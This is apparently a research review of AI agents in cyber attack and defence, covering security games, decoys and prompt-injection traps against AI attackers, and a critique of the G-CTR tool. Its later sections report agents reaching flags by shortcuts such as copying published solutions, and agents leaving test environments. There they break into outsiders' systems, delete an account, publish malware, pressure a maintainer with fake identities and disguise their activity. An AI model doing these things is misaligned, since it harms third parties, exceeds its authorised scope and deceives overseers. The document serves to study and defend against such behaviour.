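The two right-hand columns suggest that the fine-tuned models may have improved by remembering answers from training. Almost all of the improvement came from games in which the loss of a machine made no difference to the attacker's routes. Where the lost machine had been on a route, so that the answer might have to change, only the fine-tuned Mistral beat equal probabilities, and only narrowly. Each network supplied about 11 games, and the researchers divided the games between training and testing at random, so most networks probably appeared in both. If two losses leave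 a network's routes unchanged, the correct answer is the same, so a model could have learned it in training and repeated it in testing. A test on entirely new networks would show whether the models did this.

The models were also small or inexpensive, and many of their answers weren't valid probabilities. Only 9% to 62% were valid without fine-tuning, and 31% to 72% with it. So part of the gap comes from bad arithmetic and formatting, which a stronger model might avoid. The models were slower than the solver, taking 1.3 to 20.5 seconds per game compared with 0.1. A different approach is to give an agent the solver's answer instead of teaching it to imitate a solver.

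Stating a mixed strategy is also easier than playing one. In a repeated match, an agent has to choose moves its opponent can't predict, and depart from the equilibrium when the opponent shows a pattern it can exploit. The placement game only requires a model to state one set of probabilities, and win rates in STAR don't measure how predictable a model was. So there is little evidence that language models mix their moves unpredictably in security games, and some evidence that small ones can't even write down a good mix without help.

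### Training both sides together

Training against opponents might teach an agent to adapt to them if it doesn't do so by reasoning. The simplest method trains each side in turn to beat the other's latest strategy, but the strategies can cycle. In the two-server game, if the defender always watches payroll, the attacker learns to try the website. The defender then learns to watch the website, the attacker learns to try payroll, and the cycle repeats. Training against a mixture of earlier opponents reduces this problem, because an agent that beats only the latest version will lose to the older ones.

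In a small course project at Stanford, two students trained an attacker and a defender at the same time on a practice network of four machines running real software. Both sides used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The trained attacker stole login details in 71% of episodes and captured a flag in 21%, compared with 5% and 2% for an untrained copy. The share of the defender's commands that ran properly rose from 51% to 76%.

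Each figure comes from a single training run, and rewards for small steps repeatedly taught the attacker the wrong behaviour. At one stage it kept scanning the network to collect a bonus for valid commands, and at another it stopped once it had stolen a password. The comparison shows that training helped, but not that training against a learning opponent was the reason, because the other copy of the attacker had no training. A better control would train a second attacker for just as long against a defender that never changes, then test both attackers against a defender that neither had faced.

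### Deception as a push on beliefs

An agent that does form expectations about its opponent gives that opponent something to manipulate. Sahu, Paul and Macwan (2026), in *Network- and Device-Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments Using RL and LLMs*, write deception as a small push, δ, on what the attacker observes:

next belief = f(current belief, observation + δ)

The defender chooses the push that maximises the attacker's costs relative to its own. In this design, a language model imitates power-grid equipment, and a trained program steers suspicious traffic towards the model.

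Suppose an intruder finds a password that might be a decoy. Using it gains 20 points if it is genuine, but sets off an alarm and loses 30 if it is a decoy. The intruder should use it only when the chance that it is a decoy is below 40%. Decoys can help the defender in two ways. An intruder who puts the chance at 10% uses the decoy and gets caught, while one who puts it at 50% avoids genuine passwords as well. People show the second effect too. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites an experiment with 130 professional attackers, in which those who merely heard that there might be deception made less progress, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys.

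Language-model defenders in CAGE 4 often placed decoys, but the attackers followed scripts and had no beliefs to change. A defender facing a language-model attacker can also plant text, because the attacker reads everything its tools return. The planted text can be a prompt injection, which is text that the model receives as data but follows as an instruction.

Mantis, the system in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), combines the two ideas. It runs fake services that look like easy ways in, such as a login page with an error message that hints at a common flaw. These exploit the models' bias towards familiar weaknesses. Once the agent gets into a decoy, the decoy replies with text meant to derail it. In a more aggressive mode, the text leads the agent to compromise its own operator's machine. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) objects that this amounts to hacking back, so most defenders could not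 use it.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents a wider set of 15 techniques. Some hide valuable data behind misdirection, some plant tokens that reveal a language model at work, and others stall or crash the agent. They exploit models' biases, limited memory and trouble with unusual characters. Cordeiro and colleagues note that most of the techniques need no prompt injection, and report that they protected all 11 practice machines on which Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested them. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 72%, and the attackers had no instructions for recognising deception.

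Results from 2024 and 2025 may not carry over to current models. *Say Shibboleth* points out that developers increasingly train models and build scaffolds to resist prompt injection. Decoys that rely on false evidence should stay effective for longer, because an agent has to trust its tools' output to some extent.

### Decoys against newer attackers

Tests from 2026 give very different success rates for two defences that use decoys. *AgentSnare* (2026) describes a fake computer system that grows as the attacker explores it, with a small language model inventing files and database records on demand. *AgentTrap* (2026) puts a decoy beside a real flaw in a web application and adapts the decoy's replies to what the attacker has already tried. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both. With AgentSnare in place, no attacker got through to the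 real target in three attempts at each of 15 tasks. AgentTrap only cut the success rate of eight attacker agents from 95.8% to 79.2%. The real target remains reachable in both systems, so the defence works only while the attacker pursues the decoy instead.

Roh and colleagues remove that dependence. Before the application goes online, Claude Opus 4.8 reads its code, predicts where an attacker will strike, and plans fake pages and fake passwords. Ordinary software then monitors each visitor. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a fake password or attacks a predicted target, the software sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application that holds a fake secret.

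The attackers were Opus 4.8 itself and ARTEX, an open-source attack system that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. Here ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 known flaws | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, same 40 flaws | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new flaws | 15 | 0 |

Nine of ARTEX's 40 defended runs in the second row gave no valid result, but counting all nine as compromises would still give fewer than 20. The first row is the least reliable because the researchers developed the defence while watching Opus 4.8 attack the same applications. The defence also worked on the 20 new flaws, which were not used to design it.

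In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defences, its attack succeeded, but on the copy. The defence misled the attacker about where it was without making it less skilful. Still, some of the protection didn't depend on a false belief, since an attack on a predicted place was enough to trigger the switch. The software could also identify the attacker's requests with certainty, whereas on the open internet an attacker could change its address and start again as a new visitor.

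ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, and in 20 of those it had not found a working attack. In five cases the same report correctly called another item a decoy. Roh and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Prinos and others, in which models kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. That work came from the security company Horizon3.ai, whose white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) covers 21 models and 10,962 decisions, with 47 human attackers for comparison. It concludes that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on people.

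None of this shows that a decoy is better than fixing the flaw. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), by an independent researcher, tested that with small models on a mock database service that leaked a real access key. The attacker took the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none with it closed. It also took no records when a planted key replaced the leaked one, and in 19 of those 20 sessions the alarm identified the attacker and shut it out. Compared with closing the leak, the decoy added detection but no further protection. This comparison isn't relevant to the defence built by Roh and colleagues, which is meant for flaws that the owner doesn't yet know about.

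The position of the decoys also mattered. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi put them next to the leaked key. The attacker read the real key, took the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. It had no reason to look there and did not recognise the trap. In another trial, a legitimate agent that already held a valid key picked up the planted one, used it and lost its access. Decoys rely on the assumption that honest users never touch them, which may not hold for honest agents.

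### Attackers that know the signs

The strongest objection to all these results is that the attackers were naive. Cordeiro and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, asked three models to tell real services from three well-known honeypot programs. All the agents had the same tools, but half had only the raw responses to go on, while the other half also had an explanation of the signs that give these honeypots away. Across 1,544 reports, the explanation raised the share of honeypots the agents identified from 19% to 97%, and they mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. Both groups encountered the signs about equally often, so the uninformed agents had the evidence but did not know what it meant.

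This is a serious problem for anyone who runs a standard honeypot, because the signs that identify one are public. It is less serious for decoys made from a particular application's code, which have no published list of signs. The prompt also included the rule for classifying a machine, so the 97% measures how well models apply a rule and is little evidence of whether they could work one out.

General suspicion seems to help an agent much less than knowing what to look for. Roh and colleagues told their attackers in every run to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and to check them, and the defence still worked. Cordeiro and colleagues told their models exactly what to look for, as the drone study did with its warning about birds, and the capable models changed their behaviour. The experiments differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but a single study could test this by giving the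 same attacker no warning, a vague one or a precise one.

A defender can also exploit an attacker that avoids suspected honeypots by making real machines look like them. How well this works depends on how common honeypots are. With the detection rates that Cordeiro and colleagues found, if one machine in five is a honeypot, 97% of the machines that look like honeypots are honeypots. If only one in 100 is, the figure falls to 58%, even if the defender disguises no real machines. An attacker that reasons about the defender should therefore resume probing suspicious machines once it learns that this defender uses such disguises, while one that has only memorised the signs will keep avoiding them.

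## Giving an agent the computed solution of a game

The small models that Sayed and colleagues tested produced poor mixed strategies, while an exact solver took only a tenth of a second per game. A developer can therefore have a solver do the calculation and put the answer in the agent's prompt. Alias Robotics has built a system that does this, called Generative Cut-the-Rope (G-CTR). Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues describe it in *A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense* (2026), and seven of the paper's nine authors work at the company. The paper's headline result is that the attack success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9%, but the agents had a computed solution in both cases, so the rise can't show that game theory helped.

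### The intruder's rope

*Cut-The-Rope* (Rass, König and Panaousis, 2019) models an intruder who stays hidden for a long time while moving along an attack graph towards one valuable target. The intruder leaves a way back in at every step, and this chain of back doors is the "rope". The defender never sees the intruder and inspects one node at a time, for example by changing a password or reinstalling a machine. If the node is on the rope, the intruder falls back to the point just before it and has to break in again. The defender loses for good when the intruder reaches the target.

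*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) explains that the defender acts at fixed intervals, such as working days or shifts, while the intruder can move at any time.

Rass, König and colleagues (2023), in *Game-theoretic APT defense*, give the fuller version of the payoff. Suppose the defender inspects node c while the intruder follows route π from a starting point θ. The intruder's chance of reaching the target before the next inspection is

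s(c, π, θ) = 0, if c lies on the route between θ and the target

s(c, π, θ) = f(d(θ, t)) / Σ f(d(θ, v)), if it does not

Here t is the target and d(θ, t) is the number of steps from θ to t along the route. The sum runs over every node v on the route from θ to t, including both ends. The function f(n) = λⁿe^(−λ)/n! is the Poisson distribution. It gives the probability that the intruder takes exactly n steps between two inspections when the average is λ. (The constant e is about 2.718, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n.)

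Neither side knows what the other will do, so the intruder's overall chance is an average:

S = Σ x(c) · y(π) · p(θ) · s(c, π, θ), summed over all c, π and θ

In this formula, x(c) is the probability that the defender inspects c, y(π) is the probability that the intruder takes route π, and p(θ) is the defender's estimate of the probability that the intruder starts at θ. A defender with no evidence treats all starting points as equally likely. It then chooses x to minimize S, assuming the intruder will choose the y that maximizes S.

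For example, if λ is 2 and the target is three steps away, the Poisson values for 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps are 0.135, 0.271, 0.271 and 0.180, which add up to 0.857. If the defender inspects a node elsewhere, the intruder arrives with probability 0.180/0.857, or 21%. This probably understates the danger, because an intruder with time for four or more steps would also have arrived. Counting those cases gives 32%. A proof in the appendix to the 2023 paper includes them, but the main formula leaves them out.

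The solution usually concentrates inspections close to the target. Mayoral-Vilches's thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), gives a proof that the defender should guard the smallest set of nodes that cuts the target off. On a single route, the best node to guard is the one nearest the target, because the intruder may already be past any earlier node. Rass and colleagues applied the game to an attack graph for an industrial robot and varied the inspection rate from 0.5 to 1.5 times the intruder's speed. The best places to inspect hardly changed, although the chance of a successful attack did. A defender can therefore use the game to decide where to inspect without knowing λ precisely.

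### Guarding two routes

When a network has several routes to the target, the defender has to divide its inspections among them. In the earlier example of the small firm with five machines, an attacker wants a file on the records server. Without inspection, an attack succeeds with probability 0.6 on route A, which runs through the reception PC, and 0.3 on route B, which runs through the mail server. The defender can inspect only one route at a time, and an attack on an inspected route always fails.

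| | Attacker takes A | Attacker takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guards A** | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Defender guards B** | 0.6 | 0 |

If the defender guards A with probability g, an attack along A succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − g) and an attack along B with probability 0.3 × g. Both probabilities equal 0.2 when g is two thirds. If the attacker takes A with probability a, the attack succeeds with probability 0.3 × (1 − a) if the defender guards A and 0.6 × a if the defender guards B. Both equal 0.2 when a is one third.

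So the defender guards A two thirds of the time, and the attacker makes two thirds of its attempts along B. These two fractions are equal in any game of this kind with two routes in which a guard always stops the attack.

The worked example in the G-CTR paper has the same mirrored pattern. One route goes through a database and the other through a file upload and then lateral movement. The defender inspects the lateral-movement node 67.35% of the time and the database 32.65% of the time. The attacker takes the database route 67.35% of the time and the upload route 32.65% of the time, and succeeds in 3.53% of cases. For these figures to hold, an unguarded attack must succeed about 5.2% of the time through the database and 10.8% through the upload. As in the earlier game with two servers, the attacker mostly uses the option that is less likely to succeed when unguarded.

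The 3.53% cannot come from the formula printed in the same paper, which counts the attacker as successful whenever the defender fails to inspect the exact node the attacker occupies, even if the attacker is nowhere near the target. Under that formula, with the paper's stated λ of 2, an attacker starting at the entry point of the database route would succeed at least 71% of the time. The published solution fits the original payoff, in which an inspection anywhere ahead of the attacker stops the attack.

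### From an agent's log to its prompt

The original game needs a person to draw the attack graph, but G-CTR has a language model draw it from the agent's log of commands and results. In the five-machine network, the nodes might be "entered the website", "found a staff password" and "reached the mail server". The model also marks which nodes are vulnerable. G-CTR limits the graph to between 4 and 25 nodes, depending on the length of the log, partly to discourage the model from inventing nodes.

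Ordinary code then repairs the graph. It ignores loops, connects everything to a single starting point and deletes dead ends that contain no vulnerability. It also adds an artificial end point after each vulnerable node, because the game requires every target to be at the end of a route.

Next, the software scores how much effort each flaw would take to reach. The score is a weighted average of three numbers, based on the messages, tokens and money the agent used between a node and the next vulnerable one. For messages, the formula is

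score = 1 − (m − 1) / (J − 1)

where m is the number of messages between the two nodes and J is the number in the whole log. In a log of 101 messages, a flaw 11 messages away scores 0.9 and one 81 messages away scores 0.2. A high score therefore means little effort. The paper's comparison table agrees, since it assigns 1 to a flaw found in the same message and 0 to one that is unreachable. One sentence in the text states the opposite, that higher values mean greater effort, and must be a mistake. A reader who followed it could get the defence backwards. In the two-route example, a defender that confused the routes would guard A only a third of the time, and an attacker using A would succeed 40% of the time instead of 20%.

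A more serious weakness is that the score measures how long this agent took, not how hard the attack is. If the agent read a long, irrelevant web page on the way to a flaw, the flaw would look harder to reach. The token and money terms measure nearly the same thing, because the software estimates cost from tokens. It is also unclear how the game uses the score. According to one passage, it replaces the Poisson distribution, but according to another, every experiment used a Poisson distribution with λ = 2.

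A solver then finds the equilibrium in under five milliseconds, and the software turns it into a short written "digest" in one of two ways. A fixed template lists the likely routes and uses set thresholds to label steps as risky or as bottlenecks. Alternatively, a language model receives the same data with a 350-word prompt and describes the routes, bottlenecks, critical nodes and risky steps, and adds tactical advice. This takes 28 seconds on average.

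The software inserts the digest into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions included at every step. Balassone and colleagues also tried adding it to the conversation as ordinary messages, but this worked less well and disrupted the agent's reasoning in longer exercises. After about 80 more tool calls, the software updates the graph and repeats the process while the agent keeps working.

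### How good are the graphs?

In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) tested the first step on logs from five real searches for flaws in company websites, with between 47 and 358 messages each. They hired two security professionals with no connection to the project to draw reference graphs. Five language models drew graphs of the same logs and found 70% to 90% of the experts' key nodes. The models took less than a minute per graph, compared with 30 to 90 minutes for a person. GPT-4o missed the central flaw in one log.

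Overlap between nodes is a weak test, though, because the solution depends on how the nodes connect. For the longest log, GPT-4o's graph led to a defence that divided its inspections among three nodes, and the graph by OpenAI's o3 led to one that used two. The experts' graph and those of the other three models each led to a defence that made every inspection at a single node.

Most of these games were also trivial. All five expert graphs, and 19 of the 25 drawn by models, had a solution in which the defender always inspects one node, the attacker always takes one route, and no attack succeeds. The defender's equilibrium strategy in such a graph is to watch the last step before the flaw, which is easy to work out without a solver. A mixed strategy is useful only when more than one route is worth guarding.

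### What the 20.0% measures

In the main experiment, agents attacked one practice machine with a well-known flaw. All of them used alias1, a model that Alias Robotics sells, and had about 40 minutes to capture a flag. The last column gives 95% confidence ranges calculated from the counts.

| Guidance | Successful runs | Success rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 13.3% | 4–38% |
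| Equilibrium, summarised by a template | 3 of 15 | 20.0% | 7–45% |
| Equilibrium, summarised by a model | 6 of 14 | 42.9% | 21–67% |

Agents with the template digest succeeded 20.0% of the time, and unguided agents 13.3%. The paper's results section identifies the 20.0% correctly, but its abstract presents the rise from 20.0% to 42.9% as the effect of adding the digest. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later wrote that success rates had "doubled" without explaining what the 20.0% was.

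The agents on both sides of the headline comparison had an equilibrium from the same method, so any real gain between them comes from better writing. The first two rows compare agents with and without game theory, and adding it produced one more success in 15 runs. That is no evidence of a benefit, although a real one could easily have gone unnoticed in so few runs.

Even the gain from better writing is uncertain. If the two kinds of digest worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the observed one (3 of 15 against 6 of 14) would appear about a quarter of the time. A gap at least as large as the one between unguided agents and those with the model-written digest would appear by chance about 11% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 43% would require roughly 65 runs of each kind.

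If the model-written digest does help, the reason could be that the model writing it also organises the log, recalls what the agent has found and offers tactical advice, none of which requires game theory. Weaker agents have often benefited from such record-keeping, as PentestGPT's did from its task tree. The experiment had no control group of agents whose digest came from the same model and log but left out the equilibrium.

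This exercise also had no opponent, so an equilibrium was an odd thing to give an attacker. In the two-route example, an attacker that follows the equilibrium mix when nobody guards either route succeeds 40% of the time (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.3). It would succeed 60% of the time by always taking A.

The claim that guidance makes agents more consistent has the same comparison problem. The paper reports a 5.2-fold reduction in "variance", meaning the ratio of the largest to the smallest number of tool calls in a group of runs. Agents made between 512 and 3,186 calls with the template digest and between 860 and 1,034 with the model-written one. But the improvement over unguided agents was only 1.3-fold, because the template digest made agents much more erratic than having no digest. One unusual run can also change this ratio a lot.

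Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report results on 23 jeopardy-style puzzles. The company's agent solved 19 of them (82.6%) without G-CTR and all 23 with it. These puzzles also have no opponent, so the reason to use an equilibrium is no stronger here.

### One graph for attacker and defender

The attack-defence matches are a fairer test because they have a real opponent. Balassone and colleagues used two machines, Cowsay and Pingpong, both rated "very easy". Every agent again ran on alias1, and all guided agents received the model-written digest. The researchers gave guidance to a team's attacker, its defender or both. When both had it, they either worked from separate graphs or shared one graph and one running record of their findings.

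The paper reports 25 matches for each pairing, but none of its percentages is possible with that total. They fit totals of 17 to 22 matches, which give the win–loss counts below. The remaining matches in each pairing were draws.

| Guided team | Opponent | Cowsay: won–lost | Pingpong: won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | Unguided team | 7–9 of 21 | 4–5 of 21 |
| Defender only | Unguided team | 12–6 of 21 | 5–3 of 20 |
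| Both, separate graphs | Unguided team | 9–4 of 17 | 3–7 of 22 |
| Both, shared graph | Unguided team | 8–7 of 21 | 11–6 of 21 |
| Both, shared graph | Both, separate graphs | 11–3 of 20 | 9–3 of 21 |

According to the abstract, the team with a shared graph beat unguided teams about 2 to 1. That ratio comes from Pingpong, where the team won 52.4% of matches and lost 28.6%. On Cowsay it won only one more match than it lost. The Pingpong result is also uncertain, because 11 wins in 17 decisive matches is compatible with a true share of wins anywhere from 41% to 83%. The combined record of 19 wins and 13 losses would not be surprising if the two teams were equally good.

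The shared-graph team did better against the team with separate graphs, winning 55% of matches on Cowsay and losing 15%. It won 11 of the 14 decisive matches there, so the plausible range for its win rate in decisive matches is 52% to 92%. Over both machines, it won 20 of 26 decisive matches. Two equally good teams would produce a record that lopsided only about 1% of the time, so sharing the graph probably helped.

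But sharing a record could help even if nobody had computed an equilibrium. Because the two teams' machines are identical, a defender that finds a flaw in its own can tell its attacker to look for the same flaw in the opponent's. The defender can also use what the attacker discovers from outside to decide what to repair. The researchers attribute the result to combining a language model with an equilibrium, but they did not test a team that shared its record and had no G-CTR.

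Guidance for the attacker alone seems to have been useless or harmful. The researchers suspect that the attacker gave so much weight to instructions in its system prompt that it kept following a recommended route after the opponent had closed it. If so, putting the digest in the system prompt undermines its purpose, because an equilibrium describes the best play for one state of the network and a live opponent keeps changing that state.

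### Missing routes and unpredictable opponents

A solver finds the best strategy for the game described by the graph, which may differ from the real game. Suppose that in the two-route example the records server can also be reached by a third route, C, which succeeds half the time when unguarded. The agent has never seen C, so C isn't in the log or the graph. The defender divides its time between A and B as before and believes it has limited the attacker to a 20% success rate. An attacker that knows about C succeeds 50% of the time. If the graph had included C, the best defence would have limited the attacker to about 29%.

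Rass and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. When they returned in 2023 to the software behind the 2019 paper, they found that three routes passed between nodes the graph did not connect. After they corrected the routes and revised the method, one recommendation stayed the same. Another, for a defender that could inspect only certain connections, changed from a mixture of four locations to a mixture of two. They also ran simulations in which the defender could inspect only part of the graph, for instance 75% of its nodes, while the attacker could use all of it. The computed defence got worse by about as much as a simple rule of inspecting nodes at random did. It still did better than that rule, but random inspection is a weak baseline.

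Another objection, that real opponents don't compute equilibria, matters less for a defender than it may seem. In the two-route example, the defender's equilibrium mix holds the attacker to 20% on either route.

However, the attacker's half of the solution, which gives a probability for each attack route, predicts behaviour poorly. Rass and colleagues warn that a game can have many equilibria with entirely different attack routes, so a defender who uses one equilibrium to search for an intruder may look in the wrong place. The G-CTR paper, which Rass co-wrote, nevertheless describes these probabilities as how likely a rational attacker is to choose each route.

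An agent may also misuse correct advice. A defender whose digest assigns 67% of its effort to A could conclude that A is most important and guard it every time. An attacker that noticed would always take B and succeed 30% of the time instead of 20%. The scaffold could preserve the benefit of a mixed strategy by using a random number to pick the node the agent inspects next. G-CTR leaves that choice to the model, and the studies don't report whether the agents' moves matched the recommended probabilities.

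The game also fits an attack-defence match badly. In Cut-the-Rope, the intruder can break in again the same way after an inspection, whereas a defender agent can repair a flaw permanently. The payoff doesn't include availability, which decided many of the company's earlier matches. The game's defender gets no warning of an attack, but defender agents can read logs. Rass and colleagues suggest addressing this last problem by raising p(θ) for places where the defender has seen signs of an intruder.

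### The lack of outside tests

Nobody outside the group that developed G-CTR appears to have published a test of it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) extends the theory with a related game in which the defender places sensors across the network at random intervals. However, Rass helped to invent the original game, and the paper does not test whether a language model plays better with the solution in its prompt.

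To test whether the equilibrium itself helps, an outside group could fairly cheaply give some agents the correct digest and others a version with the probabilities swapped between routes. Both versions would be equally well written, with the same length and amount of detail about the network. If the agents with the swapped version did just as well against a live opponent, the equilibrium would not be helping. The test needs networks with at least two routes worth guarding, which the company's website logs mostly did not provide.

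## Winning by shortcuts and leaving the exercise

Most of the scores so far count flags or captured machines as evidence that an agent planned and carried out an attack, but an agent can sometimes get them in other ways. Suppose the five-machine network is a practice exercise with a flag on the records server. An agent may remember the flag from a published solution it saw in training, find it by searching the web during the test, guess it, or come across a copy that the organisers left on the public website by mistake. It may also leave the exercise and break into computers belonging to the organisers or to a stranger.

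The first three shortcuts make a score too high. Leaving the exercise can also harm people who never agreed to take part.

### How agents got 1,056 flags

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined agents' logs to see how common shortcuts are. They ran three American models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and three Chinese ones (Qwen 3.7 Max, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks. Every model used D-CIPHER, the planner-and-executor scaffold, with a spending limit of $3 per attempt. The 1,435 attempts produced 1,056 flags.

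Software recorded whether the flag in each attempt first appeared in output from the target, in material from elsewhere, or only in the model's reasoning. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately labelled the agent's steps and looked for the first one that exploited the target. An attempt counted as a genuine solve if the target revealed the flag after such a step. People reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning.

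| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target, as the log shows | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out in reasoning, as a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed, without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed it, found it in the test's own text, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

(Some of these counts and shares are calculated from the study's other figures.)

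The 115 flags that agents worked out in their reasoning are legitimate, since a model can solve some cryptography puzzles without running anything. That leaves 16.2% of flags with no evidence that the agent solved the puzzle.

The 72.9% includes solves that found a real but unintended way in, because the researchers had no reference solutions to compare against. A bigger problem is that a model can carry out a memorised published solution step by step, leaving a log that looks like an original attack. The 17 flags identified as memorised or looked up are therefore a minimum.

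These figures use the Claude judge's labels. Milner and colleagues write that the two judges' results were close, but don't report how often the judges agreed. They also had security researchers re-judge 92 runs without seeing the verdicts. The researchers agreed with the verdict on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the solves without a visible attack. The second figure is probably 13 of 15 cases, so the error rate for shortcuts is uncertain.

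The benchmarks differed a lot. The table gives the median across the six models.

| Benchmark | Attempts that produced a flag | Flags that followed a visible attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

The 36% score on Cybench is surprisingly low. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cites a score of 93% on the same benchmark for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the Opus 4.8 in this study. The $3 limit may explain part of the difference, but some of the puzzles were probably not working. In one Cybench attempt, Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it was supposed to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from it. In an InterCode attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it had to examine, so it called the puzzle "well-known" and produced the flag from memory.

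Requiring a visible attack lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points and changed the models' ranking. The new ranking is weak evidence about which model is better, because the choice of model explained almost none of the variation in how much a score fell, and the stricter score gives no credit for flags worked out in reasoning. Only five puzzles exposed the flag to all six models, so shortcuts were not simply a fault of certain puzzles.

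### An agent with a search engine

Agents looked up answers much more often when they had a tool for it. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to D-CIPHER and tested it on 180 puzzles from contests held between 2017 and 2023. With three older models, the average success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs showed agents copying a flag in 63 cases and using a published solution in eight. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own software, which contained all the answers.

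The two success rates correspond to 68 and 130 solves out of 540. If all 71 look-ups led to a solve, they account for the whole gain, and the agent solved slightly fewer puzzles on its own than it did without the web. The prompt encouraged look-ups by having the agent begin with a search. But human players search for techniques too, so a test without the web would be less realistic.

Reliance on memory is harder to measure. Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use anything they remembered about a puzzle, and solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. A drop that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The instruction also can't remove what a model has memorised, and its ban on "any pre-trained knowledge" may have discouraged the models from using ordinary knowledge of security.

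Their remedy is to test agents in live contests, whose puzzles have no published solutions yet. All the agents share one team account. Software between the agents and the contest keeps a separate record for each agent, so none can see what another has solved. It forwards only the first correct flag for each puzzle. The scoreboard shows only one extra team, but that team is credited with every puzzle that any agent solved.

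In five contests in 2025, the three models averaged 6.3% with two scaffolds, compared with 14.4% on the old puzzles. Lee and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to contamination (the presence of the puzzles or their solutions in the models' training data). The live puzzles may have been harder, and the ratings the researchers used to compare the contests are crude. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so old puzzles may still be useful for comparing models.

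A live contest happens only once, so nobody can repeat the test with next year's model. It also doesn't prevent exposed flags, which were nearly nine times as common as remembered and looked-up ones in the logs that Milner and colleagues examined. Keeping solutions private, as XBOW does, allows repeated tests as long as nobody leaks the solutions.

### Out of bounds on a practice network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a study by Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, reports similar behaviour on larger networks. A team of Opus 4.6 agents seemed to capture 19 of 27 flags on a 15-machine Hack The Box network, but it had read published solutions. The researchers could verify only 14 flags, the same number a single agent had captured.

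Other attackers went outside the exercise when defenders blocked them. They targeted the platform that ran the practice network, its management network and the defender's computer, until the researchers declared these out of bounds in the prompt. In one run, the attacker and the defender shared a computer. The attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrators' passwords, and used the passwords to get around the defences.

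A real intruder would also read a defender's notes, so this was good play in one sense, but it ruined the run as a test of the defences. The study doesn't report how often any of this happened. Stating the limits apparently helped, which suggests the agents were exploiting a gap in their instructions and would not have broken an explicit rule.

### Ten runs at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026, agents in an AISI test acted against people outside it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

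In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain this.

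The affected runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it left behind. The rate of nine in 43 runs is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this without such help.

AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. When somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent might do this whether it knew it was deceiving a real person or thought the person was a character in the exercise.

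### Real systems in a supposed simulation

Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company began looking for earlier cases of this kind after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic eventually found four incidents, covering seven runs, in tests built by Irregular. Every prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

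| Model | What led it outside | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to quit and couldn't | Broke into an outsider's system |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It had trouble with its target and found a real company with nearly the same name | Took user data and, in one run, deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned an attack through a public software repository | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
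| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Attacked neighbouring systems, got into one, and stopped on recognising a real company |

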